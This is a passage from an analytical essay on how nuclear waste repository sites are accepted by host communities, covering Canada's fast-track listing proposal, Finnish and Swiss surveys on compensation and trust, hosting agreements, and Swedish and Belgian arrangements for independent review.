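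The government argues that Canada needs somewhere to put its spent fuel if it wants more nuclear power, and that the repository would bring jobs and investment to the region. World Nuclear News' *Canadian repository put forward for federal support* (2026) quotes the energy minister, Tim Hodgson, on the need to show that Canada is "ready to build big in this country again".

The notice for the repository appeared in the *Gazette* on 19 September, with comments open until 26 October. Two days later, the government introduced Bill C-39, which would make the CNSC responsible for assessing nuclear projects in place of the panels it now shares with the Impact Assessment Agency. The bill would give the CNSC 300 days to finish its report, according to Mondaq's *Bill C-39, The Building Canada Strong Act, Tabled To Accelerate Project Reviews*. The current limit for a nuclear project before a review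 panel is 600 days.

### From "whether" to "how"

Opponents say the government is changing the terms after the communities agreed to them. We the Nuclear Free North's *Federal Initiative to Fast-Track Approvals for Deep Geological Repository* (2026) calls the proposal a betrayal of public trust. Brennain Lloyd of Northwatch, a member group, thinks listing the repository would probably end the full impact assessment and make approval "a foregone conclusion". She also distrusts the CNSC, which she says has never denied a licence to a nuclear project. The nearby city of Dryden has asked the government not to list it, according to nuclear-news' *Canada* (2026), a repost of an American Nuclear Society report.

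The record supports the critics on what the NWMO promised. When it announced the site in 2024, the NWMO said that the CNSC and the federal impact assessment would both independently confirm its understanding of the repository's safety. In the same announcement, Chief Clayton Wetelainen of the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation named both federal bodies and his nation's own process as sources of "intense scrutiny". His nation had called the coming review "the largest and most strenuous impact assessment in Canadian history". A community that agrees to an assessment has good reason to object if the government decides the outcome before the assessment ends.

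The safety case would still be examined if the project were listed, so critics go too far when they say listing would guarantee approval whatever the evidence. The NWMO says listing would not weaken oversight, and Mondaq's *Building Momentum* (2026), a legal bulletin on two other candidates for listing, notes that federal regulatory review and Indigenous consultation continue for listed projects. It is less clear what would happen if the examination went badly. A condition can require more boreholes or a stronger canister, but it is a poor way to stop a project because the rock is unsuitable.

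After the *Gazette* notice appeared, Lloyd also objected that it describes a 160-year project, so "we lose any assessment of the long-term safety issues" (Law, 2026, *Canada issues notice about nuclear waste repository as possible national interest project*). The NWMO estimates that the waste stays dangerous for about 400,000 years. But the agency had used the same 160-year figure in January, and its July guidelines still required the NWMO to cover long-term safety, so the figure alone doesn't narrow the review. Her objection is stronger if listing the project replaces the assessment that those guidelines are part of.

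Supporters of listing could point to Finland, where Parliament approved the Olkiluoto repository in 2001, long before the regulator had finished checking it, and this early commitment let Posiva plan for decades. But Finnish law had set the order of decisions before Eurajoki voted, whereas Canadian ministers proposed listing 19 months after the NWMO had announced its willing hosts. Posiva also still had to obtain a construction licence and an operating licence after the political decision, so the repository could still be refused at either stage. Listing would be easier to defend if the government said plainly that the CNSC could still refuse the repository on safety grounds.

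### Waiting for a decision

Ministers had aimed to decide in the autumn of 2026. By 27 November the government had listed three projects (an oil pipeline, a port expansion and the Mackenzie Valley Highway), according to Global News' *Carney lists N.W.T's Mackenzie Valley Highway as project of national interest* (2026), but not the repository. The delay is weak evidence of the government's intentions, because the government listed the highway eight weeks after its comment period ended, and only a month had passed since the repository's comment period ended.

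The Cold Lake First Nation is already arguing in court that Canada failed in its duty to consult Indigenous communities before listing the pipeline. Listing the repository could easily lead to a similar case, which would take up some of the time the government hopes to save.

The highway offers a less confrontational model. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney lists the Mackenzie Valley Highway as a project* (2026) confirms that the government listed the highway while keeping the assessment that northern treaties require. Construction still depends on the outcome of that assessment. Ministers could likewise make the repository's listing depend on the federal panel and on the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation's own process. When they announced the three candidates in June, they attached such a condition to the two northern projects but not to the repository.

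## Why do some places say yes?

Most of the communities that have agreed to host a repository already had nuclear plants, and researchers disagree about why. Some think these towns depend too heavily on the industry to refuse, while others think people who have lived beside reactors for decades are better able to judge the risk. Every host has also received money, which complicates both explanations, and a well-known Swiss survey suggests that offering money can reduce support.

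### Dependence or experience

The British social scientist Andrew Blowers introduced the term "nuclear oasis" around 1990, after noticing that places without nuclear facilities kept rejecting waste repositories. Kojo and Kari (2010) summarise his argument in *Pride-effect in a nuclear community*. Nuclear towns tend to be remote and politically weak even before the plant arrives. The plant then gives the industry economic leverage and a dependent workforce, the local economy narrows, and the town comes to depend on decisions made elsewhere. Blowers accepted that familiarity with nuclear facilities plays some part in acceptance, but he thought the unequal relationship between town and industry mattered more.

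In 2007 the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency proposed almost the opposite explanation, which it called "industry awareness". On this account, the nuclear industry has become part of local culture, and residents know roughly what it involves. They see a repository, which outsiders regard as a threat, as a way to deal with waste that is already there, and may even be proud of it.

A town can be both dependent and well informed, but the two explanations lead to different predictions. If dependence explains acceptance, supporters should be the people who expect jobs and tax revenue, and the town should be open to any waste that brings more of either. If experience explains it, supporters should be the people who trust the company they already know, and residents should be warier of a new one.

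Experience of heavy industry in general doesn't seem to be enough to make a community accept a repository. Äänekoski, one of the Finnish candidates that Posiva passed over, depends on large forest-industry plants. Some researchers had expected this to make a repository feel less alien there, but most residents opposed it.

### The Eurajoki survey

*Community Divided* (Kari, Kojo and Litmanen, 2010) reports on a questionnaire posted in June 2008 to 3,000 people in Eurajoki and six neighbouring municipalities. Of the 606 usable replies (a 20 per cent response rate), 245 came from Eurajoki. Eurajoki's council had approved the repository eight years earlier, so the survey measured how residents felt about a decision already made for them.

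One question asked whether spent fuel from Finland's two existing nuclear companies, TVO and Fortum, should go to Olkiluoto. These are the answers in per cent, and all the groups below the second row are from Eurajoki:

| Group | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurajoki, all | 42 | 23 | 36 |
| Neighbouring municipalities | 31 | 29 | 40 |
| Men | 52 | 21 | 27 |
| Women | 33 | 24 | 43 |
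| Born in 1990 or later | 31 | 15 | 54 |
| Manual and other workers | 34 | 22 | 44 |
| Top managers | 63 | 13 | 25 |
| Income under €10,000 a year | 27 | 32 | 41 |
| Income of €60,000 or more | 67 | 17 | 17 |
| National Coalition Party (centre-right) | 65 | 13 | 22 |
| Green League | 0 | 14 | 86 |

Some of these groups are very small, and the Green result probably comes from a handful of people. The replies also over-represent educated residents and probably under-represent poorer ones, which would make support look higher than it was. On the other hand, too few Centre Party supporters replied, and they were mostly in favour.

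Support was clearly narrower among residents than on the council, which had voted 20 to 7, and the gap persisted. In 2009, 4 of 27 councillors voted against expanding the repository, while 39 per cent of residents in the survey opposed an expansion for TVO and Fortum.

Richer residents were also more in favor of a repository than poorer ones, which suggests that the neediest people in a host town are not the ones pushing for it. This would make sense if managers and skilled staff expect to gain the most.

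Kari and Kojo then used the survey to compare the two accounts. Residents had rated how the repository would affect 20 aspects of local life, and Kari and Kojo measured how closely each rating tracked support for disposal at Olkiluoto. They used Kendall's tau-b, which is 0 when two sets of answers are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. The repository's effect on the respondent's own image of Eurajoki tracked support most closely (0.455), followed by its effect on satisfaction with the area as a place to live (0.442). Economic development came 11th (0.302) and employment 15th (0.274). Trust in Posiva's assessment of the risks scored 0.443, which would have put it second on the list.

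The residents also cared a good deal about whose waste it was. In Eurajoki, 42 per cent would accept a larger repository for TVO and Fortum, but only 20 per cent would accept one for other Finnish companies and 5 per cent would accept imported waste, even though more waste would presumably have meant more money. Kari and colleagues conclude that these results fit industry awareness better than the nuclear oasis account, but warn that they did not design the survey to test either.

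The conclusion is reasonable, but the correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Someone who supports the repository for any reason will probably also say that it improves Eurajoki's image, so the strongest correlation may measure one attitude twice. The low correlation for employment is also hard to interpret. Across the whole survey, 63 per cent expected the repository to be good for jobs, and a benefit that most people expect can't do much to distinguish supporters from opponents. Jobs could still be the main reason the town said yes. The preference for TVO's waste also has a second explanation, which is that the town depends on TVO.

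The evidence about the council points more towards dependence. *Compensation as Means for Local Acceptance* (Kojo, 2008) found that TVO had provided a third of the municipality's tax revenue between 1984 and 1990. A national tax reform then disrupted this income. Councillors also heard that the repository might be built a few hundred metres from the Olkiluoto site, in the neighbouring municipality, which would then collect the property tax. Fear of losing that revenue helps explain why the council dropped its ban on a repository in December 1994, after voting to keep it in 1993. Kojo concludes that accounts of Finland's smooth siting process give too little weight to this dependence and to the partnership between TVO and a few leading local politicians.

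The survey modestly supports industry awareness as an account of residents' opinions, and the council's own dealings support the nuclear oasis account of the decision. But Eurajoki prospered from its dependence on the nuclear industry, and that prosperity fits Blowers' picture badly. In the presentation *How to Cope with Nuclear Power Plants and Final Disposal?*, Jalonen (2014), the council's president, described the municipality as one of the richest of about 300 in Finland, with one of the lowest tax rates. He had every reason to present the bargain well, but 27 per cent of the municipality's income came from property tax.

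### How much did they trust the experts?

Survey results from Eurajoki, Finland, fit poorly with the common explanation that Finland and Sweden are high-trust societies. In Eurajoki, 39 per cent of respondents trusted Posiva's risk assessment and 39 per cent did not. Only 32 per cent trusted the authorities on the same question, while 39 per cent did not. More respondents disagreed than agreed that Finnish bedrock could hold nuclear waste safely (42 to 32 per cent).

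Public opinion was similar nationally. According to annual polls that Kari and colleagues reanalysed, the share of Finns who thought disposal in the bedrock was safe rose from around 15 per cent in the mid-1980s to around 30 per cent after 2001, when about 45 per cent still thought it was unsafe. Parliament approved the repository almost unanimously despite these doubts.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with Jalonen's statement that Finnish decisions rely on the regulator, STUK, because it has earned a reputation for independence. The survey's wording may partly explain this, since it asked about "the authorities" and not STUK by name, and respondents gave STUK fairly good marks as a source of information. But the main reason is probably that councillors trust the authorities more than everyone else does. *Role of the host communities in final disposal of spent nuclear fuel* (Kari, Kojo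 and Lehtonen, 2021) calls the Finnish arrangement a "bystander partnership", in which the municipality trusted the safety authorities and concentrated on its own finances. The paper draws mostly on municipal records and the minutes of committees where Eurajoki met the companies, so it describes the people who sat on those committees.

The Swedish arrangement has been called an "involved partnership". From the 1990s onwards, Östhammar kept its own organisation to follow the project. It challenged both SKB and the authorities, sometimes getting them to change what they did, and still voted yes. A host can therefore agree without taking the implementer on trust, provided it has some means of checking.

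Individuals who trust the implementer more also tend to be more accepting of a repository. In Eurajoki, trust in Posiva had a correlation of 0.581 with willingness to see the repository expanded for TVO and Fortum, well above the correlation for how much information people felt they had. But a survey taken at one moment can't show whether trust or acceptance came first, and people who already like nuclear power may trust nuclear companies for that reason. Attitudes to building another reactor at Olkiluoto were even more closely correlated with support for the expansion (0.644). These results therefore don't establish that an implementer should work on being trusted and worry less about explaining itself.

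Councillors trusted TVO even though it had not always kept its word. Jalonen recalls that the company originally announced that the waste would never stay in Eurajoki. He attributes the later acceptance to reactors that had worked well since 1978 and to the benefits they brought.

### Ignace, a town without a reactor

Ignace is a useful test because it has never had a nuclear plant. Its residents had not become used to living near a reactor, and the town did not depend on a nuclear employer when it joined the search.

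Ignace did have the remoteness and economic need that Blowers described. The township has about 1,200 people, fewer than when nearby mines were open. NWMO's *Ignace area community well being studies* (2023) record that it wants to grow to between 2,500 and 3,000, and estimate that the project could raise its population by about 80 per cent. That would bring it to roughly 2,200, which is short of its target, but few other employers are likely to offer a small town in northwestern Ontario growth on that scale.

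This need largely explains why Ignace was interested. It does less to explain why Ignace agreed, since many small, remote places have refused. Storuman and Malå had much the same reasons to want investment, but their voters rejected SKB. Remoteness was not a requirement either, since South Bruce, the other Canadian finalist, was also willing and is in a farming area close to one of the world's largest nuclear power stations.

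The long search probably influenced Ignace's decision. By the time the town decided, it had spent years reading studies, meeting NWMO staff and receiving money. *Mayor and Council of the Township of Ignace sign historic potential hosting* (2024), the township's announcement of its hosting agreement, republished by the NWMO, mentions a multi-year funding agreement that was already in place. A resident arguing for industry awareness could say that the town had educated itself during those years, while a critic could say that the NWMO had created a small nuclear oasis before it had built anything. The outcome in Ignace doesn't show which mattered more.

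Ignace shows that a town without an existing nuclear industry can say yes. An implementer that can't find a willing reactor town may find a willing town without a reactor, but it should expect the town to agree partly out of need and people to ask whether the implementer is taking advantage of that need.

### When a Swiss survey offered money

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997), in *The Cost of Price Incentives*, found that offering compensation made people less likely to accept a repository nearby. Economists used to assume that compensation could only increase support, because a large enough payment would offset the burden on neighbours.

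In 1993 Switzerland was looking for a site for its low- and intermediate-level waste, which is less radioactive than spent fuel. Shortly before a referendum, two economists had interviewers ask 305 residents around a proposed site whether they would accept the repository in their community. Just under 51 per cent said yes. The interviewers then asked the same people again, adding that parliament had decided to compensate every resident of the host community. The offers ranged from about $2,200 to $6,500 per person per year. Acceptance fell to just under 25 per cent.

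The interviewers went on to raise the offer for people who had turned it down. Only one of them changed their mind.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argue that money displaced civic duty, an effect economists call crowding out. Without a payment, a resident who says yes is accepting a burden because the waste has to go somewhere. Once everyone is getting paid, saying yes looks like selling something, and the resident can no longer take much satisfaction in it. The payment gives residents a financial reason to agree but weakens their sense of duty, and acceptance falls if the second effect is larger.

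The result has at least two other possible explanations. Residents may have taken the payment as a sign of danger, reasonably assuming that nobody would offer thousands of dollars a year for something harmless. When Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked about this, few respondents saw a link between the size of the payment and the size of the risk. That is evidence against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because people don't always know what made them suspicious.

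The other possibility is that residents were bargaining, and refused the first offer because they thought more money might be coming. The raised offers were meant to detect this, and almost nobody accepted them, which is evidence against bargaining. But someone who has just seen an offer rise after refusing it might well expect it to rise again.

Another weakness is that everyone heard the unpaid version first, so the survey can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of being asked twice. A stronger design would have randomly assigned each person to hear only one version.

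Later evidence gives the theory some support but narrows it. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied Israeli day-care centres that began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, and they kept doing so after the centres dropped the fine. This suggests that a price can change what people think they are doing, though collecting a child late is very different from accepting nuclear waste. Jenkins-Smith and Kunreuther (2001), in *Mitigation and Benefits Measures as Policy Tools for Siting Potentially Hazardous Facilities*, asked Americans about several kinds of unwelcome facility. Benefits were more effective at winning support for a landfill or a prison than for a nuclear waste repository, so payment can evidently work, but less well where people are frightened.

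The evidence that is hardest to reconcile with a simple version of crowding out also comes from Switzerland. In 1994 voters in Wolfenschiessen, the proposed host, approved the repository after being offered a real benefits package, but voters in the surrounding canton rejected it in 1995. A package negotiated for a village is quite different from a payment that an interviewer mentions on the doorstep, and by the time they voted, the villagers had also had another year to think about the repository.

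Duty and money seem to have coexisted in Eurajoki too. Nearly a decade after the municipality negotiated its compensation, 43 per cent of residents in the 2008 survey agreed that it had a moral responsibility to take the waste because it had accepted the reactors, and 33 per cent disagreed. Residents who felt this responsibility were more likely to accept an expansion. The benefits had gone mostly to the municipality, so residents did not have to feel that they were personally being paid to agree. That may partly explain why duty and money coexisted, but nobody has tested it there.

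### The Vuojoki agreement

Vuojoki is a manor house that Eurajoki owned and used as an old people's home. In January 1998 the municipality, TVO and Posiva set up a working party to discuss other uses for it. Over the next two years they used the working party to negotiate what Eurajoki would receive in return for the council's approval. Kojo reconstructed the talks from the minutes, which researchers could read only after a 2006 ruling by Finland's Supreme Administrative Court.

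The municipality's representatives wanted enough money to build a new home for the elderly, plus a moderate payment to cover the years before the repository started to yield property tax. Posiva offered to lease the manor and to lend the municipality €6.9 million for the new building. The rent would repay the loan, so in effect Posiva paid for the home in return for using the manor. The council approved the agreement in May 1999 by 20 votes to 7, on condition that Posiva name Eurajoki as its only site.

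A tax dispute ran alongside these talks. TVO was reclaiming property tax that it had paid on its reactors for 1993 and 1994. It won the first appeal, and by January 2000, after the second, the municipality had to find €1.19 million. The municipality insisted on settling the matter before the council's vote on the repository, due on 24 January. TVO agreed to buy an area of water from the municipality for €0.84 million, put €250,000 into a local business fund over five years, and lend the municipality €2.35 million cheaply. As part of the settlement for 1993, it had already promised a €0.5 million loan to the company building an ice rink.

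TVO said that it could not compensate anyone for legally required taxes and that the deals were separate. They were formally separate, but in the weeks before a vote that it badly wanted to win, the company was both taking money back from the municipality and replacing it.

In March 1999 the municipality drafted a request to the government for a higher property tax on the repository, arguing in part that the repository would increase safety risks. TVO and Posiva objected, and the municipality removed the argument. Kojo thinks this was an important win for the companies, because a host citing safety risks in an official document would have changed the public debate. He also thinks that local leaders trusted the safety case, and that this trust made it possible to discuss money at all.

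The sums were modest. Kojo and Kari note that local politicians knew to some extent that they could have pushed for more. Eurajoki was competing with Loviisa, so it had reason not to ask for too much. The larger benefit was the property tax, which Posiva estimated would reach up to €1.8 million a year.

### Sweden paid the loser more

Unlike Finnish municipalities, Swedish ones don't collect property tax, so Östhammar and Oskarshamn could not expect that revenue from a repository. While both were still candidates, they chose to negotiate jointly with SKB rather than compete. In 2009, shortly before SKB chose the site, they agreed on an investment programme worth 1.5 to 2 billion kronor. About three-quarters of the value would go to the municipality that didn't get the repository, and the rest to the one that did.

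This makes more sense as a way of sharing gains, though it looks backwards as a way of persuading a town to accept a repository. The chosen municipality would get the construction work and the permanent jobs, while the other would have given years to the process and received much less, although Oskarshamn was also in line for the canister plant. As a useful side effect, neither council could accuse the other of agreeing to host the repository for too little money, and neither had a financial reason to play down its doubts to win.

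### The Canadian agreements

The Canadian sums are larger and the contracts are much longer. Ignace would receive nearly C$170 million between 2024 and 2105, in 2025 dollars, according to Northern Ontario Business' *Ignace and nuclear waste organization ink historic agreement*. South Bruce would have received C$418 million over 138 years, according to the Municipality of South Bruce's *Mapping Our Future*. South Bruce has about 5,800 residents, so Ignace did considerably better per person:

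- Ignace: C$170 million ÷ 82 years ÷ 1,200 residents ≈ C$1,700 a year each.
- South Bruce: C$418 million ÷ 138 years ÷ 5,800 residents ≈ C$520 a year each.

These figures are rough because the periods differ and Ignace expects to grow. They also count money that goes to the municipality as if residents received it directly. The C$170 million is about 0.65 per cent of the C$26 billion that the NWMO expects the repository to cost.

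Ignace's money comes as annual payments, payments at project milestones, a fee for placing fuel in the repository and a discretionary sum, according to a summary by the Township of Ignace (2024). The township received C$1.5 million in August 2024 for completing its decision process, and the Township of Ignace (2026) announced in May 2026 that the C$10 million discretionary payment had arrived. The NWMO's terms with the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, the other host, are not public, but nuclear-news reports that the nation's members received payouts in March 2025 from a milestone payment to their government.

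Under its agreement, South Bruce would get C$4 million if it declared itself unwilling and C$8 million if it was willing but the NWMO went elsewhere. After the NWMO chose Ignace, Bayshore Broadcasting reported that South Bruce had confirmed it would receive two payments of C$4 million, one for taking part and one for being willing. The first payment is easy to defend because it compensates a community that spends years on the question, even if it then says no. The second is harder to defend because it rewards South Bruce for saying yes, even though it never had to host anything.

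Both agreements were public before the communities decided, so residents could see how much money was involved. This was an advantage over Eurajoki's closed working party. According to CTV News' *'Just the first step': South Bruce signs nuclear waste hosting agreement*, South Bruce's mayor encouraged people "not to get caught up in the money".

They could also see what Ignace would give up. Under the Township of Ignace's *Ignace Hosting Agreement*, the payments compensate the township for all reasonably foreseeable effects of the project, and the township waives any right to ask for more. The NWMO may later add fuel from sources that the agreement doesn't cover, including new small reactors. It must notify the township, let it comment, and pay the placement fee on the extra fuel, but the contract doesn't let the township refuse. The federal government is now planning ten large reactors, so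 this clause may matter more than the headline sum.

### When is payment fair?

The case for paying a host community is strong. The whole country has used the electricity, while one community gets the construction traffic, the permanent loss of land and any effect on its reputation. Without payment, that community would be subsidising everyone else. At most, the Swiss survey shows that offering payment can be a poor way to win people over. The country can still owe the community compensation even if the offer makes residents suspicious.

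Exploitation is also a serious worry. It is more likely when a payment is small because the town has few alternatives or the implementer has another candidate. Critics tend to object that a payment is too large for a poor town to refuse, but a larger payment leaves the town better off than a smaller one if the regulator applies the same safety standard whatever the host receives. Judged by the hosts' bargaining position, the Swedish deal does best because the two municipalities refused to bid against each other. The Finnish and Canadian hosts both negotiated while the implementer had a rival candidate.

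A large payment can still do damage if it discourages people from asking about the risk. The Vuojoki talks came closest to this when the municipality dropped its safety argument at the companies' request. A host should be able to take the money and keep saying publicly that the project is dangerous. A payment that depends on the host's silence is bad for everyone who relies on it to warn of danger.

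What happens to a town that says no also matters. Eurajoki was prosperous enough to manage without a new home for the elderly, and the minutes suggest that it had no plans for one until the idea became useful in the negotiations. The tax refund put more pressure on the town, because refusing could have left it €1.19 million short with no company willing to help. South Bruce was in a better position because it was guaranteed C$4 million if it refused.

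Ignace is the hardest case. The township says its C$10 million will go towards infrastructure, capital costs and future investment, and a richer town could pay for much of that without hosting nuclear waste. Ignace's residents are entitled to decide that a repository is their best chance of keeping the town alive, so excluding it from the search because it needs the money would be patronising. But a government that wanted to be confident in their answer could have funded the basic repairs first, whatever they decided, and left the NWMO to compensate them only for the burden of hosting the repository.

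## How can a community check what the developer tells it?

A community can check an implementer's claims only if it can pay people who understand them. The implementer has most of the data and expertise, while a municipality such as Östhammar has only 22,400 residents to draw on. Sweden therefore made the nuclear industry pay for the municipalities' own reviews and, for some years, for reviews by the industry's critics.

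Money alone may not be enough, because independent experts can be hard to find. Arne Kaijser of KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, said at a workshop that the Swedish nuclear industry had paid for much of the research on geology and corrosion, which created a potential conflict of interest (National Academies, *Lessons from Nuclear Waste Siting*, 2022).

### From the reactors to the town hall

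The Swedish money reaches a municipality in five steps:

1. The reactor companies pay a levy on every kilowatt-hour they generate. In 2025 it was 5.6 öre at Forsmark, 8.4 at Oskarshamn and 10.0 at Ringhals, according to the Swedish National Debt Office's *How is nuclear waste management to be financed*. There are 100 öre in a krona.
2. The Nuclear Waste Fund, a state body, invests the money. Most of it will pay for the repository and for dismantling the reactors.
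3. By the end of September, a municipality that is due to host a repository applies to the Debt Office for its costs in the following year.
4. The Debt Office decides which costs to cover, up to a ceiling of 10 million kronor.
5. The Fund pays the municipality in advance.

The ceiling is tiny by the industry's standards. At Forsmark's 2025 rate, the levy raises that much from:

10,000,000 kronor ÷ 0.056 kronor per kWh ≈ 179 million kWh.

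Forsmark's three reactors generate this in two or three days at full power. The levy will probably fall, since a draft in *Remiss av kärnavfallsavgifter och säkerhetsbelopp för 2027–2029* (2026) by Riksgälden (the Debt Office) puts Forsmark's rate at 3.1 öre. A separate rule caps grants, so a lower levy would not automatically reduce them.

SKB cannot cut off funding to a municipality that asks awkward questions. According to the Nuclear Waste Fund, the Debt Office, and in some cases the government, decides how the Fund's money may be used. The companies that pay the levy suggest two members of the Fund's board, but the board's role is to manage the investments. The municipality of Östhammar reported that the Debt Office approved most of its request for 2026 but refused to pay for a cultural initiative and a book project, and that the municipality appealed to the government.

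The rules on eligible costs are stricter than they first appear. *Finansiering av kommuners medverkan i frågor om slutförvar* (2023), a Swedish government bill, describes how they developed. A 1996 law covered only the cost of informing residents, including the cost of following the project closely enough to do so. A later reform added the council's own review under environmental law, where it has a veto. The reform did not cover reviewing the parallel application under nuclear law, which deals mainly with safety, because the municipality does not decide that application. Östhammar and Oskarshamn objected that the two reviews overlap, and that learning about a subject to inform residents is hard to separate from learning about it to write an opinion.

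The 2023 bill proposed paying for more of the municipalities' work from 2025, including their part in the regulator's step-by-step safety checks and their comments on the research programme that the industry publishes every three years. Funding for their part in the safety checks would end when the regulator approves routine operation, expected around 2038, although the repository is not due to close until about 2100. After the approval, municipalities could still claim money for informing residents and reviewing the research.

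SKB and another nuclear company, Sydkraft Nuclear Power, supported the payments but questioned whether anyone except the regulator should review a safety report, given the expertise needed. Their concern is reasonable, since municipal staff won't recalculate how groundwater moves through the rock, but a municipality can still ask what the calculation leaves out and hire an expert to find out.

### The Oskarshamn model

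Oskarshamn was the first municipality to get this funding. It asked for it in 1993, after SKB announced plans for a canister plant there, and from January 1994 it could draw up to 2 million kronor a year. In May 1995 the government extended the offer to every municipality that agreed to a feasibility study. Elam and Sundqvist credit Oskarshamn with setting the precedent.

Oskarshamn used its grant to hire advisers on long contracts, including some who had worked for SKB or the regulator. When SKB proposed a feasibility study in 1995, Oskarshamn spent 17 months on public debates, leaflets to every household and a vote among older schoolchildren before it agreed, whereas Östhammar agreed within four weeks.

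Six working groups then followed SKB's study, and four of them covered the same subjects as SKB's own teams. A councillor led each group of five or six people. The other members were a civil servant and people from local organisations, and an outside expert advised each group. The groups briefed the municipality's representatives before each meeting with SKB, the regulators and the county.

Oskarshamn called this approach the Oskarshamn model. The municipality helped produce the evidence but made its own decisions, and only after the regulators had given their views. The full council supervised the work, so residents could vote out the people responsible. The municipality also treated environmental groups and the experts they brought as a resource.

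In March 2002 the council agreed to deep drilling on 13 conditions. They included these:

- The investigation would cover only spent fuel from Swedish reactors, in the volumes SKB had published.
- SKB would explain more clearly how its safety analysis related to the criteria for choosing between sites.
- The regulators would compile and evaluate research that had reached different conclusions from SKB's.
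- The canister plant would not start work until the government had reviewed and decided on a repository site.

The condition about contrary research is probably the easiest for other communities to copy. It makes people who know the field responsible for finding serious critics, so a town with few contacts among scientists doesn't have to find them itself.

Östhammar also set conditions, but most of the 15 were routine, such as unlimited access to the results and summaries that residents could understand. In the early years it relied on a group of party representatives and four civil servants. It later built a larger organisation, which Sjöberg, the mayor, describes in *Östhammar and the Repository* as having a unit of civil servants, a committee that informs the public and a council that deals with terms and conditions. Sjöberg says that the municipality is "not for or against" the project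 and that it needs outside money to employ staff and educate politicians.

Funding a review does not guarantee that a community will accept the project. Malå used the new grants to commission an independent review of SKB's feasibility study before its 1997 referendum, and voters still rejected the project. Storuman had voted two years earlier without such a review, and many residents thought their municipal administration supported SKB's study.

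### Paying the critics

Environmental groups had to wait longer for funding. At a June 1997 meeting to plan a national forum on nuclear waste, they challenged both SKB's method and its search for a site. The municipalities called them unconstructive, and the government's coordinator went ahead with the forum without them.

From 2005 the groups could also draw on the Nuclear Waste Fund. In 2004 the Swedish Society for Nature Conservation, Friends of the Earth Sweden and others had set up a joint organisation, the Swedish NGO Office for Nuclear Waste Review (MKG). It had an office in Gothenburg with two or three staff, according to MKG (2023).

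Support from the Fund ended 12 months after the public announcement of SKB's application. The announcement came in January 2016, so the groups lost access to the Fund in 2017, before the environmental court had given its opinion. The government then paid them from the state budget until 2023.

A ministry proposal of July 2022, Regeringen's *Långsiktig finansiering av kommuners och ideella föreningars medverkan i frågor om slutförvar* (2022), would have reopened the Fund to them. The new government that took office that autumn dropped the proposal, arguing that the project had entered a more technical stage and that the public could largely follow it through the municipalities. MKG closed its office on 31 December 2023, and volunteers now run the organisation.

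SKB, Sydkraft Nuclear Power, Vattenfall and a group called Kvalitativ kärnavfallsinformation opposed continued funding, so MKG's claim that only the nuclear industry was against it is nearly right. The regulator wanted the government to define the groups' role first, and both host municipalities supported the funding. Vänsterpartiet, the Left Party, called the government's choice unfortunate in a parliamentary motion.

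The government's reasoning is hard to follow, because volunteers are less able to keep up without paid experts when a stage is more technical. Municipalities still have money, and critics can apply for general environmental grants. But the bill also stops municipalities from passing their grants on to local environmental groups, so critics depend on a council's willingness to raise their concerns.

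### The copper dispute

The dispute over SKB's copper canisters is the best test of what this reviewing achieved. In its safety case, SKB assumes that copper hardly corrodes in oxygen-free groundwater, except where sulphide reaches it. From the 1980s, researchers at KTH reported experiments in which copper seemed to react with the oxygen-free water itself and release hydrogen. If they were right and the reaction continued, canisters could fail much sooner than SKB expected. SKB replied that any such reaction would stop long before it did serious damage.

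The environmental court heard both sides in 2017. Its opinion of January 2018 listed several uncertainties, including the disputed reaction, deep pits in the metal, cracking, brittleness caused by hydrogen and the effect of radiation on all of these. The court advised the government to allow the repository only if SKB could show that the repository would be safe despite them. The environmental groups announced that the court had said no, in a statement republished by the French anti-nuclear network Sortir du nucléaire (2018). Their statement exaggerated the court's position, because the opinion was conditional and the government made the decision.

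The regulator endorsed the application on the same day. It had heard much the same evidence but was answering a partly different question. The court wanted the doubts about the canister settled before the government allowed the project, whereas the regulator was reviewing the first of several safety reports and could demand more detail before construction and again before operation. The regulator's approach is reasonable if it is prepared to stop the project later, after SKB has spent billions of kronor.

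According to MKG's *News and events*, SKB sent the government its extra evidence in April 2019, saying that copper corrosion was not a problem and that the court had been misinformed and lacked the competence to judge it.

SKB also had evidence from an experiment called LOT, in which it had kept copper in repository-like conditions for twenty years at its underground laboratory near Oskarshamn. In October 2019 MKG reported that SKB had secretly retrieved some of the samples, and in February 2020 MKG raised the matter with the government. The following month MKG reported that SKB would publish the results and that the regulator would check their quality. This is MKG's account, but it illustrates the problem, because nobody outside SKB could have examined the samples without SKB's cooperation.

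MKG's *Östhammars community tells the government they accept the repository for spent fuel* says an experiment showed extensive corrosion and pitting, contrary to the assumptions in the safety case. SKB attributed the corrosion mainly to oxygen trapped at the start. The regulator brought in outside consultants to review the results.

Östhammar's council voted yes in October 2020, before that review had finished. Swedish law required the government to ask for the municipality's answer, but the government had not yet asked. Some councillors wondered why the municipality was in such a hurry. MKG warned that the council might be basing its decision on inadequate evidence.

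The regulator kept its view in 2021, so the council's early vote did no visible harm, but it was still a poor use of a veto. The government didn't decide until January 2022, so Östhammar would have lost little by waiting for the review. Polls had long shown local support of 70 to 80 per cent, and the council would probably have said yes anyway, but it would have had a better answer for the residents who disagreed.

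Critics got SKB to produce more evidence and, by MKG's account, also got the LOT results published and checked. Kaijser told the workshop that corrosion experts from outside the nuclear field had pointed out that radiation could cause corrosion, which the nuclear scientists had neglected to examine. But the critics did not change the canister material, the site or the regulator's conclusion, and their later court challenges failed. Although an independent review can't settle how copper will behave over 100,000 years, it can make it harder for an implementer to leave out an inconvenient result.

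### Belgium's partnerships

Belgium let residents help design the facility itself. It needed a site for low-level waste, which is much less hazardous than spent fuel and can go into concrete structures at the surface. From 1999 the national waste agency, ONDRAF/NIRAS, set up partnerships with municipalities that already had nuclear sites, including neighbouring Dessel and Mol. Members included local associations, businesses, politicians and the agency. Each partnership received about €250,000 a year from the agency, enough to employ a small staff and commission studies. Volunteers in working groups reviewed the design, and the municipal council had the final say.

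Two communities accepted the facility, though the agency needed only one. The government chose Dessel, and the project kept both communities involved. According to Anne Bergmans of the University of Antwerp, who also spoke at the National Academies workshop, residents influenced the roof's design and had the structure raised to fit an inspection gallery. The gallery lets inspectors look for leaks from below.

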